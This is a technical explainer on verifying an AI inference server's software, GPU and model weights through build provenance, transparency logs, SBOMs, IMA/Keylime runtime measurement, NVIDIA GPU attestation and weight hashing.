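| Level | What the service must provide | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed provenance for the image that the build machine starts from | Changes to that image on its way to the service |
| 2 | A signed report of the machine's boot, checked against signed reference values | Changes made through the build service's own controls |
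| 3 | The same, with hardware also attesting the host | Changes made through the hypervisor |

At level 2, whoever makes the build image has to publish reference values for the bootloader, kernel, root filesystem and build agent (the program that carries out the build). The agent also has to link its boot report to the specific build, so that a service can't show a report from a clean machine and run the build on a different machine. In practice, level 3 means a confidential virtual machine. Even then, the customer has to trust the service's control software, because it checks the attestation and supplies the build's instructions.

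The Build Environment track is not yet part of the SLSA standard. In early December 2026, the current version was 1.2 and the track appeared only in the working draft, according to SLSA's *Tracks*. SLSA warns that the track's requirements are "subject to significant change". A build service can't yet claim a settled Build Environment level, so a customer who wants this kind of evidence today has to assess a particular system such as Kettle.

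### Catching a release made for one victim

An operator that wants to copy one customer's prompts could add the copying code to its source, run a genuine attested build, publish correct reference values for the new image and route only that customer's requests to the servers running it. Every check described so far would succeed. The customer could find the added code by reading the source, but few customers will, and everybody who reviewed the source saw the normal version.

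A transparency log is a public, append-only list of releases. The customer's software refuses any server whose measurement isn't on the list, which makes it hard to run a release secretly. The software can check a measurement without downloading the whole list, because the log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree and signs the root. With eight entries, an *inclusion proof* for entry 3 consists of three digests: that of entry 4, the combined digest of entries 1 and 2, and the combined digest of entries 5 to 8. The customer's software hashes these together with entry 3 and checks that the result is the signed root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 digests.

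The dishonest operator now has three options:

- It can leave the special release out of the log, in which case the customer's software won't connect.
- It can enter the release, where anyone watching the log will see a version that the operator never announced.
- It can collude with whoever runs the log to show the victim a different list from everybody else's. This is a *split-view attack*.

A *consistency proof* defends against a split view by showing that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. The victim's list and the public list have different entries in the same position, so no valid proof can connect them. Independent witnesses compare the signed roots they receive and endorse only those that pass this consistency check. Hugenroth and colleagues assume that enough witnesses are honest, and established logs such as Sigstore's rely on the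 same assumption.

The log exposes the release but doesn't block it, so somebody has to watch the log. A watcher who finds an unexplained digest also needs the source or the image to learn what the release does. If the operator instead puts the copying code in the release that all customers use, and has it act only on one account, the log will look normal and only somebody who reads the code will find it.

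Vendors can also use the log for the more routine task of revoking builds affected by a newly discovered flaw in a compiler or in processor firmware. They can add revocation notices for those builds, and verifiers can demand recent proof that the log contains no such notice for a release.

### Does the SBOM list everything?

An image with a perfect build history can still have an incomplete SBOM. Hugenroth and colleagues note that the signed build document can include an SBOM's digest, which prevents anyone from swapping the list later but doesn't ensure that the list is complete. Kettle's provenance document lists every dependency in the lockfile, but not what those dependencies contain.

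Most SBOMs come from automatic tools, and these tools disagree. *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares Trivy, Syft, Microsoft's SBOM Tool and GitHub's Dependency Graph on 7,876 open-source projects. All four missed dependencies, and their lists were inconsistent, partly because each tool reads a project's dependency files in its own way. An attacker can exploit this by declaring a package in a form that the installer can read but the SBOM tool can't, so that the package is installed but left off the list.

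Accurate lists are especially hard to produce for Python because a project's dependency file often names only the packages that the developer chose. The installer works out the rest, and the result depends on the date, the Python version and the machine. *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that resolves dependencies as the installer does. The paper reports that the generator's precision (the share of listed components that are really there) and recall (the share of real components that are listed) were on average 60% higher than those of the best existing tools, with a tenth as many false positives. An improvement this large from imitating the installer suggests that the existing tools' lists were poor.

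Containers are easier in one respect, because the packages are already installed and a scanner can see their exact versions. But *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection* (O'Donoghue et al., 2024) found that, across 2,313 container images, the number of known vulnerabilities reported for the same image varied with the SBOM generator and the file format. Tools have changed since these studies, but a verifier still shouldn't treat one scanner's output as a complete list. Running two scanners and looking into the differences takes little effort, though it won't find anything they both miss.

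### Libraries hidden inside Python packages

Both of them are likely to miss compiled code inside a Python package. A package for Linux has to work on many distributions, so its publisher can't assume that a particular image decoder is present. The publisher runs a tool such as auditwheel, which copies the decoder's compiled file into the package. The package's metadata lists its Python dependencies but not the decoder, so a scanner that relies on the metadata misses it.

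GPU libraries can be missing from the list for a similar reason. In the thread on Debian's mailing list, PyTorch needed cuDNN, but Debian's packaging tool couldn't find any package that owned the file. Another package had downloaded it during installation without registering it. A scanner that relies on the system's package records would miss it too.

PEP 770, a Python packaging standard accepted in April 2025, lets publishers declare such code in SBOM files. It reserves a directory called `sboms` in each package's metadata for one or more of these files, in a format such as CycloneDX or SPDX, so scanners can find them. The package's RECORD file also covers the SBOMs, so nobody can alter them without changing the package. A tool like auditwheel is well suited to write the list because it copies the libraries into the package and can often identify the system package each one came from.

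The standard is voluntary and does not help with packages already published. It also depends on publishers knowing what their packages contain. A copying tool can detect separate library files, but PyTorch's bundled projects arrived as source code. Some of that code may be compiled into PyTorch's own libraries, so somebody has to list those projects by hand.

Deriving the list from what the build actually used would be better. *Attestable Build Chain* (Muto and Suzaki, 2026) does something close to this on an AMD confidential virtual machine. The Linux kernel logs a digest of each file that the build opens or runs and extends a TPM register with that digest. A verifier compares the log with the hashes in the SBOM and with approved digests for the compiler and other tools. In the paper's tests, the verifier caught both an altered SBOM and an unapproved tool.

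Muto and Suzaki tested the method on only four open-source projects, the largest with 1,534 files, and each project had to either use the build tool Bazel already or be adapted to it. The log is also noisy because a build opens many files that don't affect the output, so it is easier to confirm that the build used a listed file than to show that an unlisted file matters. This kind of log also can't show what went into a library that arrives already compiled, and the largest libraries on a GPU server arrive that way.

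### Do SBOMs stop attacks?

Critics say that SBOMs don't stop supply-chain attacks, and past attacks support this. At SolarWinds, an SBOM made from the source code would have been correct and shown nothing wrong, while one made from the finished product would have given the true digest of a backdoored file. An SBOM of a system with the malicious version of XZ Utils would have listed a real release from the project's own maintainer. LiteLLM's malicious versions were on Python's official index under the official name. In each case, the SBOM would have been accurate but would not have revealed the attack, because no one yet knew that the software was malicious.

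The narrower claim is that an SBOM helps people find affected software once they know what to look for. The usual example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library, which was made public in December 2021. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that the library was a hidden dependency in more than ten million software projects. An organisation with complete lists could have searched them for the library's name instead of inspecting its software product by product.

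This argument is partly convincing, but it has less evidence behind it than its supporters imply. Zhang and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum report in which 54% of large organisations named poor visibility into component dependencies as a key cause of cyber incidents. That shows that organisations feel the lack of this information, but not that those with SBOMs recover faster. The White House's complaint about "unproven" software accounting is fair to that extent.

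The benefit also depends on the list being complete. An operator who trusts an incomplete list may be worse off than one who knows it is unreliable and checks the software itself.

Measurements make an accurate SBOM more useful because they let a user act on it without the operator's cooperation. When LiteLLM announced the two bad versions, a verifier with SBOMs for a provider's approved images could have searched the SBOMs for those versions, removed the matching images' reference values, and refused to send prompts to any server still running those images. This would have worked only if the SBOMs listed exact versions.

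## How is software checked after boot?

The example server's registers describe a boot that may have happened months before a user asks for them. Since that boot, the server may have downloaded the vLLM container, installed a security update and received new settings from a management tool. None of this changes the signed registers unless a program on the server extends them.

In *Full Trust Alchemist*, Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) describe how the software on rented machines changes after boot. Tools such as cloud-init and Ansible set up accounts, networks and security rules. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, software installed by an administrator can modify a deployment as it arrives, adding a "sidecar", an extra container beside the one the customer requested. On a model server, the boot measurement would be the same whether the sidecar was a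 harmless usage monitor or a program that copies prompts.

To check the software that runs after boot, an operator can either put all of it in a read-only image before boot or measure each file as the machine loads it.

### Freezing the software

A read-only image is much easier to verify than a writable one because, with dm-verity, one root hash in the measured command line covers every file on the disk. An update requires a new image, a new reference value and a restart. This is tolerable for a server that runs a single model, because the operator can start the new image on a spare machine and then move the traffic over.

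The server also has to refuse to run code from outside the protected disk. It needs writable storage for temporary files and caches, and Linux will normally run programs saved there too. The `noexec` setting stops the kernel from starting programs on a writable disk, but Python can still read a script from that disk and run it.

Rebuilding the whole disk for every new version of vLLM is also a nuisance. Many operators would rather include only the container's digest in the disk image.

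### Pinning a container by its digest

Container images follow a format from the Open Container Initiative, an industry standards group. An image has layers, which are archives of files that the container software unpacks on top of one another, and a configuration file with settings such as the command to run. A short file called the manifest lists the digests of all of these, so the manifest's own digest covers the whole image. An operator can refer to an image in two ways, shown here with invented names:

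```text
registry.example/inference-server:2026.11.30
registry.example/inference-server@sha256:5c1e...
```

The first line ends in a tag, a label that the registry's owner can usually move to another image. The second line ends in the manifest's digest, so it can refer to only one image. The container software computes the digests of what it downloads and rejects anything whose digest doesn't match.

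Suppose the start-up script on the example server's read-only disk contains the second line. The root hash covers the script, and the signed registers cover the root hash. A verifier can therefore open its own copy of the disk and see exactly which container the server will start, even though the container arrives after boot. The script should also fix the options that the operator passes to the container, since one of them could turn on prompt logging.

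Container software checks an image's layers as they arrive, but it doesn't normally check the files again after unpacking them. In a confidential virtual machine, the disk belongs to an untrusted host, which could alter those files later. The virtual machine therefore has to keep them in its protected memory or on storage that detects changes.

The container's SBOM can go into the same registry as a separate object whose "subject" field contains the image's digest. A verifier that knows the digest can ask the registry for every object with that subject. Attaching an SBOM doesn't change the image's digest, so the author can correct the list without releasing a new image. But anybody with permission to upload to the registry can attach one, so the verifier still needs a signature from somebody it trusts. An image built for several kinds of processor has an index above its manifests, with its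 own digest, so a verifier that searches for a manifest's digest won't find an SBOM attached to the index.

### Measuring files as they load

The software on some machines changes too often to freeze. For these machines, the Linux kernel includes the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which records a file's digest before the machine uses the file. IMA dates from 2004, according to *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for similar measurements on Arm chips.

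A policy file determines which events trigger a measurement. A typical policy covers these:

- somebody starts a program
- a program loads a shared library as executable code
- the kernel loads a driver
- the administrator's account opens a file to read it

The policy can also exclude whole filesystems. The demonstration policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* starts by excluding `/proc`, which looks like a directory of files but contains live information from the kernel.

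When a file triggers a measurement, IMA computes the file's digest *d* and adds an entry with *d* and the file's path *n* to a log. It then extends PCR 10. Leaving out some length fields, the calculation is

PCR10_new = H(PCR10_old ‖ H(*d* ‖ *n*))

The first entry in IMA's log is a digest of the boot registers, which connects the log to the boot before it. A verifier replays the log against a signed copy of PCR 10, just as it replays the boot log. Each entry's hash covers the file's path as well as its digest, so an attacker can't relabel an entry the way they can change the descriptions in a boot log. Lacko and Švenda suggest that IMA's log is a separate file because its hundreds of entries may not fit in the limited memory reserved for the boot log.

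Gedela and Yaswanth tested two more attacks on their anti-cheat system, which uses IMA. Their server rejected all 100 reports from machines with a substituted program and all 100 logs with duplicated entries. They wrote these attacks themselves, as they did for their other tests.

Programs start in a slightly different order on each boot, so nobody can predict the final value of PCR 10. The verifier therefore has to look up each log entry in an allowlist, a list of acceptable paths and digests.

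IMA on its own only records measurements, so a malicious program will still run. An extension called IMA-Appraisal compares each file with a value computed in advance and can block files that don't match, much as Secure Boot does during boot. *PDRIMA* lists several other extensions, including one for text files that IMA doesn't cover, and points out that all of them depend on the kernel not being compromised. An attacker who takes over the kernel can't remove entries already in the register, but can stop IMA from adding new ones.

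### Turning packages into an allowlist

An SBOM with exact versions and hashes is a good starting point for an allowlist. For the example server, the builder could make one like this:

1. Take each package's version and archive digest from the SBOM.
2. Download the archive and check its digest.
3. Unpack the archive and compute the digest of every file, using the same hash algorithm as IMA.
4. Record each digest together with the path where the file will be installed.

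Checking software after boot makes components missing from an SBOM easier to notice. If an SBOM omits the JPEG2000 decoder and the decoder is a separate file, an allowlist made from that SBOM will lack the decoder's digest, so the verifier will raise an alarm as soon as vLLM loads the file.

Some legitimate files, however, have no digest in any package. Packages often include scripts that change the system's configuration during installation, and the resulting files match nothing in the archive. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) gives this as one reason updates break integrity checks. One proposed remedy is for distributions to include a signature for each file in their packages, so that a verifier could accept a new file based on who signed it. This doesn't help with files changed by the configuration scripts, and every distribution would have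 to change how it makes packages. The paper instead describes a separate repository of modified packages, which doesn't need the distributions' agreement.

IMA can also miss Python code. When someone passes a script to an interpreter, IMA by default measures only the interpreter, as Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, pointed out to the kernel's integrity developers. The example server's log could therefore include the Python interpreter and vLLM's compiled libraries but omit most of vLLM's own code, which is written in Python. A policy that measures every file the server reads would cover that code, but it would also measure a lot of ordinary data.

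### Continuous attestation with Keylime

IMA produces the log, but another program has to request it repeatedly. Keylime does this, and *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes its four parts. An *agent* on the monitored machine collects the IMA log and the TPM's quotes. A *registrar* confirms that the agent's attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. A *verifier* evaluates the evidence and sends a revocation notice if it finds the machine untrustworthy. Administrators manage Keylime through a command-line tool called the *tenant*.

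*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested Keylime on physical servers that customers rent whole. Keylime detected a violation from the quote and the IMA log in less than a second. About three seconds after a server was compromised, the other servers had cut their encrypted connections to it. Continuous attestation limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because an unapproved program on a model server could still read any prompts that arrived in those seconds.

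False alarms are the main difficulty in daily use. Sasaki and colleagues summarise a case study in which Ruffin and colleagues tried continuous attestation with Keylime and IMA and found that unexpected operating system updates made uncompromised machines fail. When an automatic update replaces a library, the machine loads a file whose digest isn't on the allowlist, and the verifier can't distinguish this from an attack. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection by IMA.

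Researchers have tried generating the policy dynamically, so that the allowlist changes along with the software. According to Sasaki and colleagues, this helps but still depends on continuous online monitoring. The check remains useful if the operator computes the new digests from the distribution's signed packages before the update reaches the server. If the operator copies them from the updated server instead, a malicious update would pass the check. On a dedicated model server, the operator could turn off automatic updates and install new versions on a schedule, but a frozen image would then give the verifier the same assurance with one digest instead of thousands.

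An allowlist that keeps changing also makes past decisions hard to audit. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes recording each policy over time in Rekor, a transparency log, along with the registrar's decisions about which key belongs to which TPM. If somebody later discovers that an attacker compromised the registrar, the log helps show which attestation records are affected.

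The example server couldn't use Keylime as it stands. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the software supports only TPM-based attestation, and the server has Intel's registers instead of a TPM. It would need a virtual TPM, but these usually run on the untrusted host. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) puts the virtual TPM inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. Keylime accepts only TPMs with a certificate from a manufacturer on its list, so the virtual TPM's certificate has to pass that check. The rest of the protocol works unchanged. Galanou and colleagues object that such designs need changes to the virtual machine's firmware and kernel modules, which makes them hard to use on standard cloud services.

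### Frozen tools that record a changing machine

Galanou and colleagues combine the two approaches. They freeze the software that does the checking and recording, and let it measure whatever arrives later. Their prototype runs in an AMD confidential virtual machine and relies on eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small, restricted programs into a running kernel. Attached at the points where the kernel decides whether to allow an action, these programs can also refuse it. The system has five parts:

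- The *local pre-verifier* runs from the initial RAM disk. It checks the root filesystem and the configuration policy against digests in the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers.
- The *policy enforcer* applies the configuration and controls access to files. One of its eBPF programs prevents every other process from loading or changing eBPF programs. Another restricts access to the directory that holds the logs, policies and evidence.
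- The *recorder* collects the measurements, using IMA, eBPF or its own file hashing.
- The *reporter* creates a new key pair at each start and has the AMD processor include the public key in its signed report. It signs the evidence with the private key and adds the verifier's nonce.
- The *attestation and configuration server* receives requests and checks who is allowed to make them.

A verifier first checks the processor's report, which identifies the reporter's key and shows that the approved versions of these tools started. The verifier can then accept later evidence signed with that key, even though the processor never measured the files that the evidence describes.

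The first use of the system is building software. IMA records the files that the build opens or runs, and labels each entry with the build job's number. A small eBPF program watches for Git commands and records the source repository's address and the commit. This is meant to catch *repository spoofing*, in which an attacker sets up a slightly altered copy of a trusted repository. If the build fetched from the copy, the evidence would contain the copy's address or an unexpected commit.

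After the build, the scanning tool Syft produces an SBOM in SPDX format that includes the hash of the finished artifact, while the policy enforcer prevents other processes from interfering. The reporter signs the artifact, the SBOM and the job's logs, then ties them to a hardware report. This makes it very hard to replace the SBOM afterwards, but Yu, Song and colleagues found that Syft can still miss dependencies. A verifier can look for missing dependencies by comparing the SBOM with the IMA log, much as Muto and Suzaki do.

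### Several customers on one machine

The second use is in a confidential virtual machine that several customers share. IMA keeps a single log for the whole machine, so a customer who asks for it also learns which programs the others run. Galanou and colleagues give each workload its own directory, measurements and policy, and the reporter releases only the part that a customer may see. Customers authenticate their requests with a digital signature. They can ask for a new measurement of particular files at any time. The recorder then hashes the files into a tree and returns the root.

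In *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation*, Ferro, Bravi and colleagues (2025) address the same problem by modifying IMA. They give containers separate namespaces and connect IMA to Keylime, so that a customer sees measurements only for one container and its dependencies. They report low delays and fast verification regardless of the number of containers.

On the example server, which runs one model for many users, this separation would mainly help by letting an outside auditor check the vLLM container without seeing the operator's other software. A user deciding whether to send a prompt should be less satisfied with such a partial report, because a program that copies prompts might be in the part the operator withholds.

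### What the measurements cost

Galanou and colleagues ran their tests on a 16-core AMD server:

| Operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Checking a 2.6 GB root filesystem and the policy | 2.63 seconds per start |
| Loading IMA | 0.09 seconds per start |
| Opening a file with the eBPF guards on | No measurable slowdown |
| IMA during one build of the Linux kernel | About 5% slower |
| IMA during 64 simultaneous kernel builds | 62% slower |
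| IMA during 8 simultaneous builds of OpenSSL, an encryption library | 3.4% slower |
| IMA during 64 simultaneous OpenSSL builds | 58% slower |
| Producing the boot report | 5.9 milliseconds |
| Measuring 12 small files and reporting on them | 12.2 milliseconds |

Most of the system adds little overhead. Opening a protected file was slightly faster with the guards on, but the difference was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The processor itself took 5.3 of the 5.9 milliseconds needed for a boot report. According to the paper, response times stayed below 3.6 milliseconds with up to 128 requests at once, but this figure looks wrong because a single request took 5.9 milliseconds.

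Galanou and colleagues attribute IMA's overhead to the fact that it records file accesses across the whole machine, including those of unrelated workloads. The Git tracker, which records only a few events, added negligible delay even with 64 builds.

Compiling the Linux kernel is close to the worst case for IMA because it opens so many files. An inference server loads its libraries and weights once and then works mostly from memory, so IMA should slow its start-up more than its responses. This is a guess, because Galanou and colleagues leave machine learning workloads to future work.

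### Blocking code that isn't on the list

An earlier system, *SBOM.EXE* (Sharma, Wittlinger and colleagues, 2024), used a component list to block unknown code instead of just recording it. It was designed to protect Java programs against attacks like Log4Shell, in which an attacker sends a line of text that makes a logging library download and run the attacker's code. Checking the library's digest doesn't detect the attack, because the approved library on disk doesn't change. The malicious code arrives as a new *class*, the unit in which Java loads code.

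SBOM.EXE makes an index of permitted classes before the program goes into service, from three sources:

1. It hashes every class in Java's standard library.
2. It reads the program's SBOM, downloads each listed package from the public repository Maven Central and hashes the classes inside.
3. It runs the program's tests and records any classes that Java generates along the way.

In the Log4Shell test, these sources contributed 24,085, 1,269 and 27 classes. A watchdog hashes each class as Java loads it and stops the program if the class isn't in the index.

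Generated classes are hard to check by hash because Java may give them different names, or put their parts in a different order, each time it generates them. SBOM.EXE therefore replaces the changing names with a fixed word and sorts the bytes before hashing. Sorting presumably weakens the check, since two classes with the same bytes in a different order would get the same hash.

Sharma and colleagues reproduced Log4Shell and two other critical vulnerabilities, and SBOM.EXE stopped all three attacks before the malicious class ran. They also tried it on three ordinary programs, and each one initially set off false alarms:

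- PDFBox, which edits PDF files, loaded four classes that its tests had never triggered. An extra test fixed this.
- Ttorrent, a download tool, loaded 11 unlisted or altered classes. Ten of them differed because the packages on Maven Central contained older compiled code than the version in use. The researchers added a test and hosted the packages themselves.
- GraphHopper, a route planner, loaded five. Some had random names that changed at every start, so SBOM.EXE never became fully compatible with it.

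A false alarm is worse here than with Keylime because the watchdog shuts the program down. The watchdog slowed programs by an average of 1% or less once they had warmed up. Start-up time rose from 5.9 to 7.4 seconds for PDFBox and from 0.9 to 1.3 seconds for GraphHopper, though the measurements varied a lot between runs.

### Could this work for a Python inference server?

SBOM.EXE works only on Java classes, so it can't protect vLLM, but Python allows a similar check. Since version 3.8, Python's *audit hooks* can notify a monitoring function when a program imports a module, and the function can stop the import. A related feature lets an operator inspect a file before Python runs it as code. An operator could use these to compare each file's digest with the one in the package's RECORD, which would cover the scripts that IMA misses, while IMA measures the compiled libraries. However, the hooks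 run inside the Python process, so an attacker who already controls that process may be able to bypass them.

An allowlist for vLLM would also have GraphHopper's problem. When vLLM starts, it can generate and compile code for the particular model and GPU to run faster, and it saves the results in a cache. No package contains these files, so an allowlist made only from packages would reject them. The builder could run vLLM once on the same type of GPU, include the resulting cache in the read-only image, and configure the server not to compile anything new. Otherwise, the verifier has to accept some code that appears in neither the SBOM nor the image.

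## How are the GPU and the model weights checked?

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU's firmware or the model weights, so a verifier could account for every program in the example server's virtual machine and still not know what computes the answers. The B200 GPU has its own small processors, and the Intel chip can't detect what firmware they run. The weights are nine gigabytes of data that are usually loaded after boot, and many SBOMs omit them because they aren't code.

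### What the GPU proves about itself

A flash chip on the card holds the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU, and NVIDIA's driver loads the rest of the GPU's firmware from files on the virtual machine's disk. The GPU runs only firmware with NVIDIA's signature, but as with Secure Boot on a PC, an old version with known flaws can still have a valid signature. Anyone who controls the host can also change the GPU's security settings. The verifier therefore needs a report from the GPU as well.

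Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how this happens on the H100, a GPU from the Hopper generation that preceded the B200's Blackwell:

1. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret, using a standard protocol for authenticating devices called SPDM. They derive 44 keys from it to protect the traffic between them, which passes through memory that the host can read.
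2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. It starts with the key that signs the GPU's reports, continues through an identity key fixed in the chip at manufacture, and ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and VBIOS.
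4. The verifier downloads two signed manifests of reference values from NVIDIA, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version.
5. It compares the measurements with the values that the manifests allow. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.
6. If everything matches, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

In NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) give the same order for both GPU generations. The shared keys come first, then attestation, and only then any program that uses the GPU. Asad and Grunseid instead say the GPU doesn't release its session keys until attestation succeeds. In both accounts, the model can't start before attestation.

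NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that the current verifier can report for each GPU. They include whether the nonce matched, whether any certificate has expired, whether both manifests fit the installed versions, and whether debugging is on. One item still requires the GPU to be from the Ampere or Hopper generation, which would exclude the Blackwell-generation B200. The documentation is presumably out of date, since NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* also covers manifests for Blackwell.

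Attestation can also fail on a genuine GPU that nobody has tampered with. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so attestation fails.

### The driver that the driver manifest doesn't cover

Despite its name, the "driver" manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The reply adds that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". A user in the thread reports compiling and loading a modified version of the kernel driver, after which GPU attestation still passed.

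The kernel driver holds the session keys, so a doctored driver could pass every GPU check and then give the host the keys to the traffic. The processor's evidence therefore has to cover the driver, which on the example server means keeping it on the dm-verity disk whose root hash is in the signed registers. The SBOM should list the driver and the GPU firmware files separately, because different parts of the evidence cover them.

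### Combining the two reports

A valid processor report and a valid GPU report might come from different machines. An operator could run the model on an unprotected GPU and forward a report from a genuine one elsewhere.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) addresses this by nesting one report inside the other. The virtual machine first obtains NVIDIA's report on all its GPUs, then embeds it in the user-data field of the TDX report, along with details of the machine. Since that field holds only 64 bytes, the virtual machine presumably embeds a digest. A builder could use SHA-512, whose output is exactly that long:

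user data = SHA-512(GPU report ‖ nonce)

*C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on confidential machines, also puts the GPU's evidence in a combined report, with the processor as the anchor for both.

Nesting shows only that software in the virtual machine supplied this GPU report, as with an SBOM digest in the same field. The verifier must also recognise that software and know that it sends work only to the GPU it has checked. An operator who then forwarded messages to a genuine GPU elsewhere would gain little, because that GPU would do the work and only it would have the keys.

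The verifier also has to decide who checks the GPU's evidence. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, either a program in the virtual machine or NVIDIA's remote service can do it, and the remote service returns a signed result. Intel describes an arrangement in which its own service appraises the TDX evidence and NVIDIA's service appraises the GPU's. Checking locally removes the need to trust NVIDIA's remote service, but the verifier still has to trust NVIDIA itself, which makes the chip, issues its certificates and publishes the reference values.

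### Servers with several GPUs

When a model is too large for one GPU, the connections between GPUs also need protection. On Hopper servers, NVIDIA supports a mode in which one confidential virtual machine controls eight GPUs and the four switches that link them. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic among the GPUs.

A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could read this traffic, but would need an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary links and would probably have to modify the circuit board. The reply calls the mode an explicit trade-off between performance and security. Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links in hardware. Another thread on the forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, says they do so at close to full speed.

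A verifier of an eight-GPU machine needs a report from every GPU and, on Hopper, from every switch. One of NVIDIA's optional claims identifies the connections from each GPU to its switches, so the verifier can check for unexpected ones. Network cards also matter when a model runs across several machines. A page on the IETF's wiki shows that NVIDIA publishes separate manifests for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, switches and network cards.

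The example server has one GPU, so its verifier needs one GPU report and two manifests.

### What outsiders can't inspect

An outsider can confirm that a GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's manifest, but can learn little about what they represent. The sample manifest in NVIDIA's guide gives SHA-384 digests for entries named "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1", but doesn't describe the firmware behind them. The user who modified the driver also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply didn't offer a way. The manifest therefore can't serve as an SBOM. If researchers found a flaw in a library inside the firmware, a customer would have to rely on NVIDIA to identify the affected versions.

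Gu and colleagues found that the kernel driver is the only open-source part of the system. They couldn't determine how the GPU's security processor gets its firmware, and NVIDIA's patents and presentation conflict on which component produces the attestation report.

The researchers read all 16 megabytes of the H100's control registers from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, which suggests that the firewall works, but 1,042 locations returned other values. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of those locations do. The host could also read the headers of encrypted messages between the driver and the GPU, and could sometimes infer the type of command from them. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

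The H100 blocks access to its memory during use instead of encrypting it, because NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the connections inside.

### Three ways to check the weights

The simplest way to check the weights is to hash the single file that contains them. The server copies the file into the virtual machine's protected memory, hashes that copy and loads the same copy onto the GPU. If it hashed the file on disk and then read it again to load it, the host could swap the file between the two reads.

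The time needed is the file's size divided by the hashing speed. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that a model of about 8.6 gigabytes took up to 26 seconds to hash on a processor, depending on the algorithm. That is about 0.33 gigabytes per second at the slow end, which gives:

- 9 GB ÷ 0.33 GB/s ≈ 27 seconds for the example server's weights
- 1,000 GB ÷ 0.33 GB/s ≈ 50 minutes for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters

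A delay of 27 seconds at start-up is tolerable, but 50 minutes is a problem for an operator who wants to add servers quickly when demand rises. An ordinary hash is hard to speed up because each step in processing the file needs the result of the one before.

The second method takes advantage of the fact that publishers usually split large models into several files, called shards. The publisher hashes each file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. An invented one for the example model might contain:

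```text
config.json                         sha256 2c90...
tokenizer.json                      sha256 a71e...
model-00001-of-00004.safetensors    sha256 88b3...
model-00002-of-00004.safetensors    sha256 f04d...
model-00003-of-00004.safetensors    sha256 19c6...
model-00004-of-00004.safetensors    sha256 d5a2...
```

Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), takes this approach. A server can hash four shards at once on four processor cores, which would cut the time from 27 seconds to about seven if the disk can keep up. The manifest also shows exactly which files the publisher hashed, which the G7's model hash leaves unclear. The server should refuse any file that isn't on the list, because otherwise an attacker could add one. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) call Model Signing a crucial building block but note that it doesn't record how a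 model was produced.

The third method is to put the model's files on a separate dm-verity disk. The kernel checks blocks as the server reads them, so there is no separate wait before loading. The total amount of hashing is similar, because the server reads nearly every block anyway. The hash tree for nine gigabytes takes up about 71 megabytes.

Whichever method the operator chooses, the signed evidence has to cover the digest. The builder can write the expected digest into a start-up script on the measured disk, which ties that image to one model. Or a measured program can hash the model and extend one of the processor's run-time registers with the result before loading the model. This lets the operator change models without building a new image, and a verifier can still see which model the server loaded.

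### Hashing on the GPU

Sentry moves the hashing to the GPU. It divides the weights in GPU memory into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to a separate thread to hash. Other threads then combine the digests in a hash tree. Thousands of threads can work at once because the hash of one block doesn't depend on the hash of any other.

The weights of different layers are usually scattered across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of collecting them:

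- Copying everything into one continuous area first needed as much extra memory as the model itself, 8.6 gigabytes for the largest one tested.
- Hashing each layer separately needed only 54 megabytes extra and gave a digest for each layer, but was usually the slowest.
- Hashing the layers where they lay, with a table of their addresses, also needed 54 megabytes and was usually the fastest.

On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the third version ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary method on a CPU. At the top speed, a 26-second hash would take about a tenth of a second. The gain was largest with the SHA3 algorithm and smaller with SHA-256, because modern CPUs already have special instructions for SHA-256. Four GPU models produced identical digests, so a verifier doesn't need a separate reference value for each.

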